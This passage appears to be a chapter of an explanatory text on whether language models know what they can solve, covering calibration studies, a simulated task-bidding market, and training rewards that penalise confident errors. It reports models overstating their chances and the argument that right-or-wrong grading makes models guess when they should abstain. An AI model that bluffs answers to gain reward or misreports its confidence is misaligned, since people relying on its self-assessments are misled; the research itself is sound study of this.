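In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose its own tasks. They asked it for 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, and the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

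| Study | Model | When it gave the estimate | Average stated chance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fradkin and Krishnan | GPT-5.2 | Before | 63% | 81% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan | Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 77% | 81% |
| Fradkin and Krishnan | Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 93% | 81% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 99% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 61% | 27% |
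| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 73% | 35% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Before | 62% | 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell by almost 60 percentage points between the easier repairs in one study and the harder ones in the other, while its stated chance of success rose slightly. The two studies used different instructions and tools, so the rise may mean little, but the model's estimates plainly didn't reflect that it mostly fails the harder tasks. The physicians in Meyer and colleagues' study did much the same with their easier and harder cases.

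Task difficulty therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared models across a range of tasks and also found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Like the people who took calibration training, a model can appear underconfident or overconfident depending on how hard the test is.

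Khaitan and colleagues' result also arose partly because the model selected the problems. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates above 50% will include a disproportionate share of those it overrated. Sosa's hunter would have the same trouble if her sense of distance varied from day to day and she shot only when she felt sure.

Even so, the mathematical estimates contained useful information. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it assigned at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.714, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes, several of which depended on related proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 50% to every problem. Someone who knew the model's record and assigned 10% to every problem would have scored about 0.093. A mathematician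 could sensibly use the estimates to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to decide whether the attempt is worth the expense.

Kaddour and colleagues also found that confidence usually fell as models worked, which complicates the finding that it grows. The copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched the work put the chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through, when the actual success rate was 27%. The doubt was no more informative than the earlier confidence, since Claude's estimates dropped by an average of 46 points for attempts that succeeded and 38 for those that failed. The study used newer models, harder tasks and a separate copy looking for signs of confusion, and any of these differences may explain why confidence fell instead of rising.

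Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs in finished work reduced its overconfidence. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on good work and 12 on bad, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 8 points on good work and 16 on bad, which would be a real improvement if it held up, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

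Not all of the newest models are better calibrated than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The gap was 12 points for Claude Opus 4.1, 14 for Opus 4.5 and 7 for Opus 4.6. It was 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as 3.1 Pro. A human tester had a smaller gap than any of the models.

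Models are optimistic in some forecasts about themselves and pessimistic in others. The models in Fradkin and Krishnan's study greatly underestimated how much text they would have to process. Gemini 3 Pro predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens (pieces of words) per task and used about 56,000. In *AgentTime* (2026), models predicted how many minutes they would take, and they usually overestimated. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%.

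### What misjudgement costs in a market

Fradkin and Krishnan wanted to know whether models could compete for work by naming a price. They turned each forecast into the lowest payment at which the model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure. If we ignore the small cost of computing, a model that states a chance p should ask for at least

$$b=\frac{2(1-p)}{p}$$

In each simulated auction, a computer drew a price between $0 and $1, and the model got the job if its minimum was below that price. At a stated 63% chance of success, GPT-5.2's average, the minimum is $1.17, so the model can never win. At Gemini's 93%, the minimum is 15 cents and the model wins 85% of the time. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and Gemini won 84.6%. Both had solved the same number of tasks, and their true success rate of 81% called for a minimum of about 48 cents. GPT-5.2 lost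 a good deal of profitable work by underestimating its chances, while Gemini accepted jobs at prices too low to cover its failures.

The researchers then gave each model a card showing its pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated chance of success, and whether it had been overconfident or underconfident. This is calibration feedback, whereas Barkan and colleagues' contractors saw results one at a time. Across the six models, the average stated chance rose from 73% to 81%, close to the pass rate of 79%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 11 points to 6.

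Average profit per task did not improve, going from 8.5 cents to 8.2. The models' Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, but using each model's overall pass rate as the forecast for every task would have scored slightly better. The card gave the models their average performance, but to raise profit they needed to know which of the 93 tasks they would fail.

One bidder's overconfidence also harmed the whole group in a small market where the six models actually competed for 50 tasks. The models completed 29 tasks in the first run and 23 in a repeat. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute these results mainly to Gemini winning tasks that other models would have done better. With a version of the card, the models completed 28. The two identical runs differed by as much as any gain from the card, so these totals are weak evidence.

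### Learning in a conversation and learning in training

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it. The weights stay fixed during a conversation. In the contract experiment, earlier failures influenced the model's next decision only because they were in the text it was processing. Each of the 512 sequences started without that text, so the model kept no lessons from one sequence to the next. Someone can preserve a lesson by writing it down and supplying it again, as Fradkin and Krishnan did with the card.

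Training changes the model itself, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a rule gives each one a score (the reward), and a procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

A penalty for errors can therefore work in two ways. The $1 penalty in a contract is information that a model may use or disregard, and GPT 4.1 largely disregarded it. A lower reward in training changes the weights directly. If developers want models to know their limits, the scoring rule's penalty for confident mistakes matters a great deal, and the usual rules add no extra penalty for them.

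### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring keeps models guessing, like students in an exam with no penalty for errors. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

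A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know, so it should guess however poor its chances are. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first admits it doesn't know those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. A developer who trains or selects models by this score will prefer the one that guesses.

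Such grading puts a model in the position of Sosa's competition archer, who must always shoot. Kalai and colleagues would make it more like the hunter by announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) The cautious model still scores 60, while the guessing one scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44. Barkan and colleagues' contracts, with $1 to win and $1 to lose, correspond to a threshold of 50%.

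Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which supplied the software repair tasks for several of the self-forecasting studies. Kalai and colleagues would rather change how such tests are scored than add new tests for false answers, because developers compete on the well-known ones.

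The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A grader that ignores stated confidence gives a model no reason to exaggerate it. The model could guess and add that it had a 10% chance of being right, but under this grading it gains nothing from keeping track of that figure.

### Making confident errors expensive

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made the training reward depend on the model's stated confidence as well as its correctness. The model answers a question and states its confidence q that the answer is right. It earns the usual one point for a right answer, then loses the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which is the answer's Brier score.

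| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

The cost of an error thus rises with the confidence behind it, and faster than in simple proportion, since doubling the stated confidence makes a wrong answer four times as expensive. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

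As with the weather forecasters, exaggeration lowers the expected reward, because the second term is zero only when q equals p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If only calibration were rewarded, the model could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Here that strategy earns zero, while any honest attempt with some chance of success earns more on average.

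Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. They tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science. In the table, the gap is the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

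| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Gap | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term barely reduced the model's accuracy on questions similar to those in training, and it nearly eliminated miscalibration there. On unfamiliar sets, ordinary training made calibration error slightly worse than no training, while the Brier term roughly halved it. The remaining error of 21 points is still seven times the error on the questions the model had trained on, and Damani and colleagues concede that calibration error on new tasks is often high in absolute terms.

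The model's discrimination carried over best and was almost as good on the unfamiliar sets as on the practised questions. People who took calibration courses mostly carried over their lower confidence instead. The model's remaining error was a wrong level of confidence, which someone with a record of its results can correct.

Most of the improvement came from the Brier reward. Instructing the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the gap on similar questions only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier reward had a gap of 9 points even when the researchers let it skip that reasoning.

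In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict which questions they could answer. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the results were promising, but it remained hard to get the skill to carry over to different kinds of question. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the work matters mainly as early evidence that models struggle to judge their own competence on unfamiliar tasks.

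Damani and colleagues' model stated its confidence after answering, so their result doesn't establish that the same reward would help a contractor decide which tasks to accept. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a Brier-type reward to agents that state their confidence at each step of a task. Its measurements before training show what such a reward would have to improve. In the first few steps, the untrained agents separated tasks they usually completed from those they usually failed with an AUROC of about 0.83. For separating good from bad attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 in one case and 0.46 in the other, close to guessing. Over whole attempts, a count of the steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' stated confidence did.
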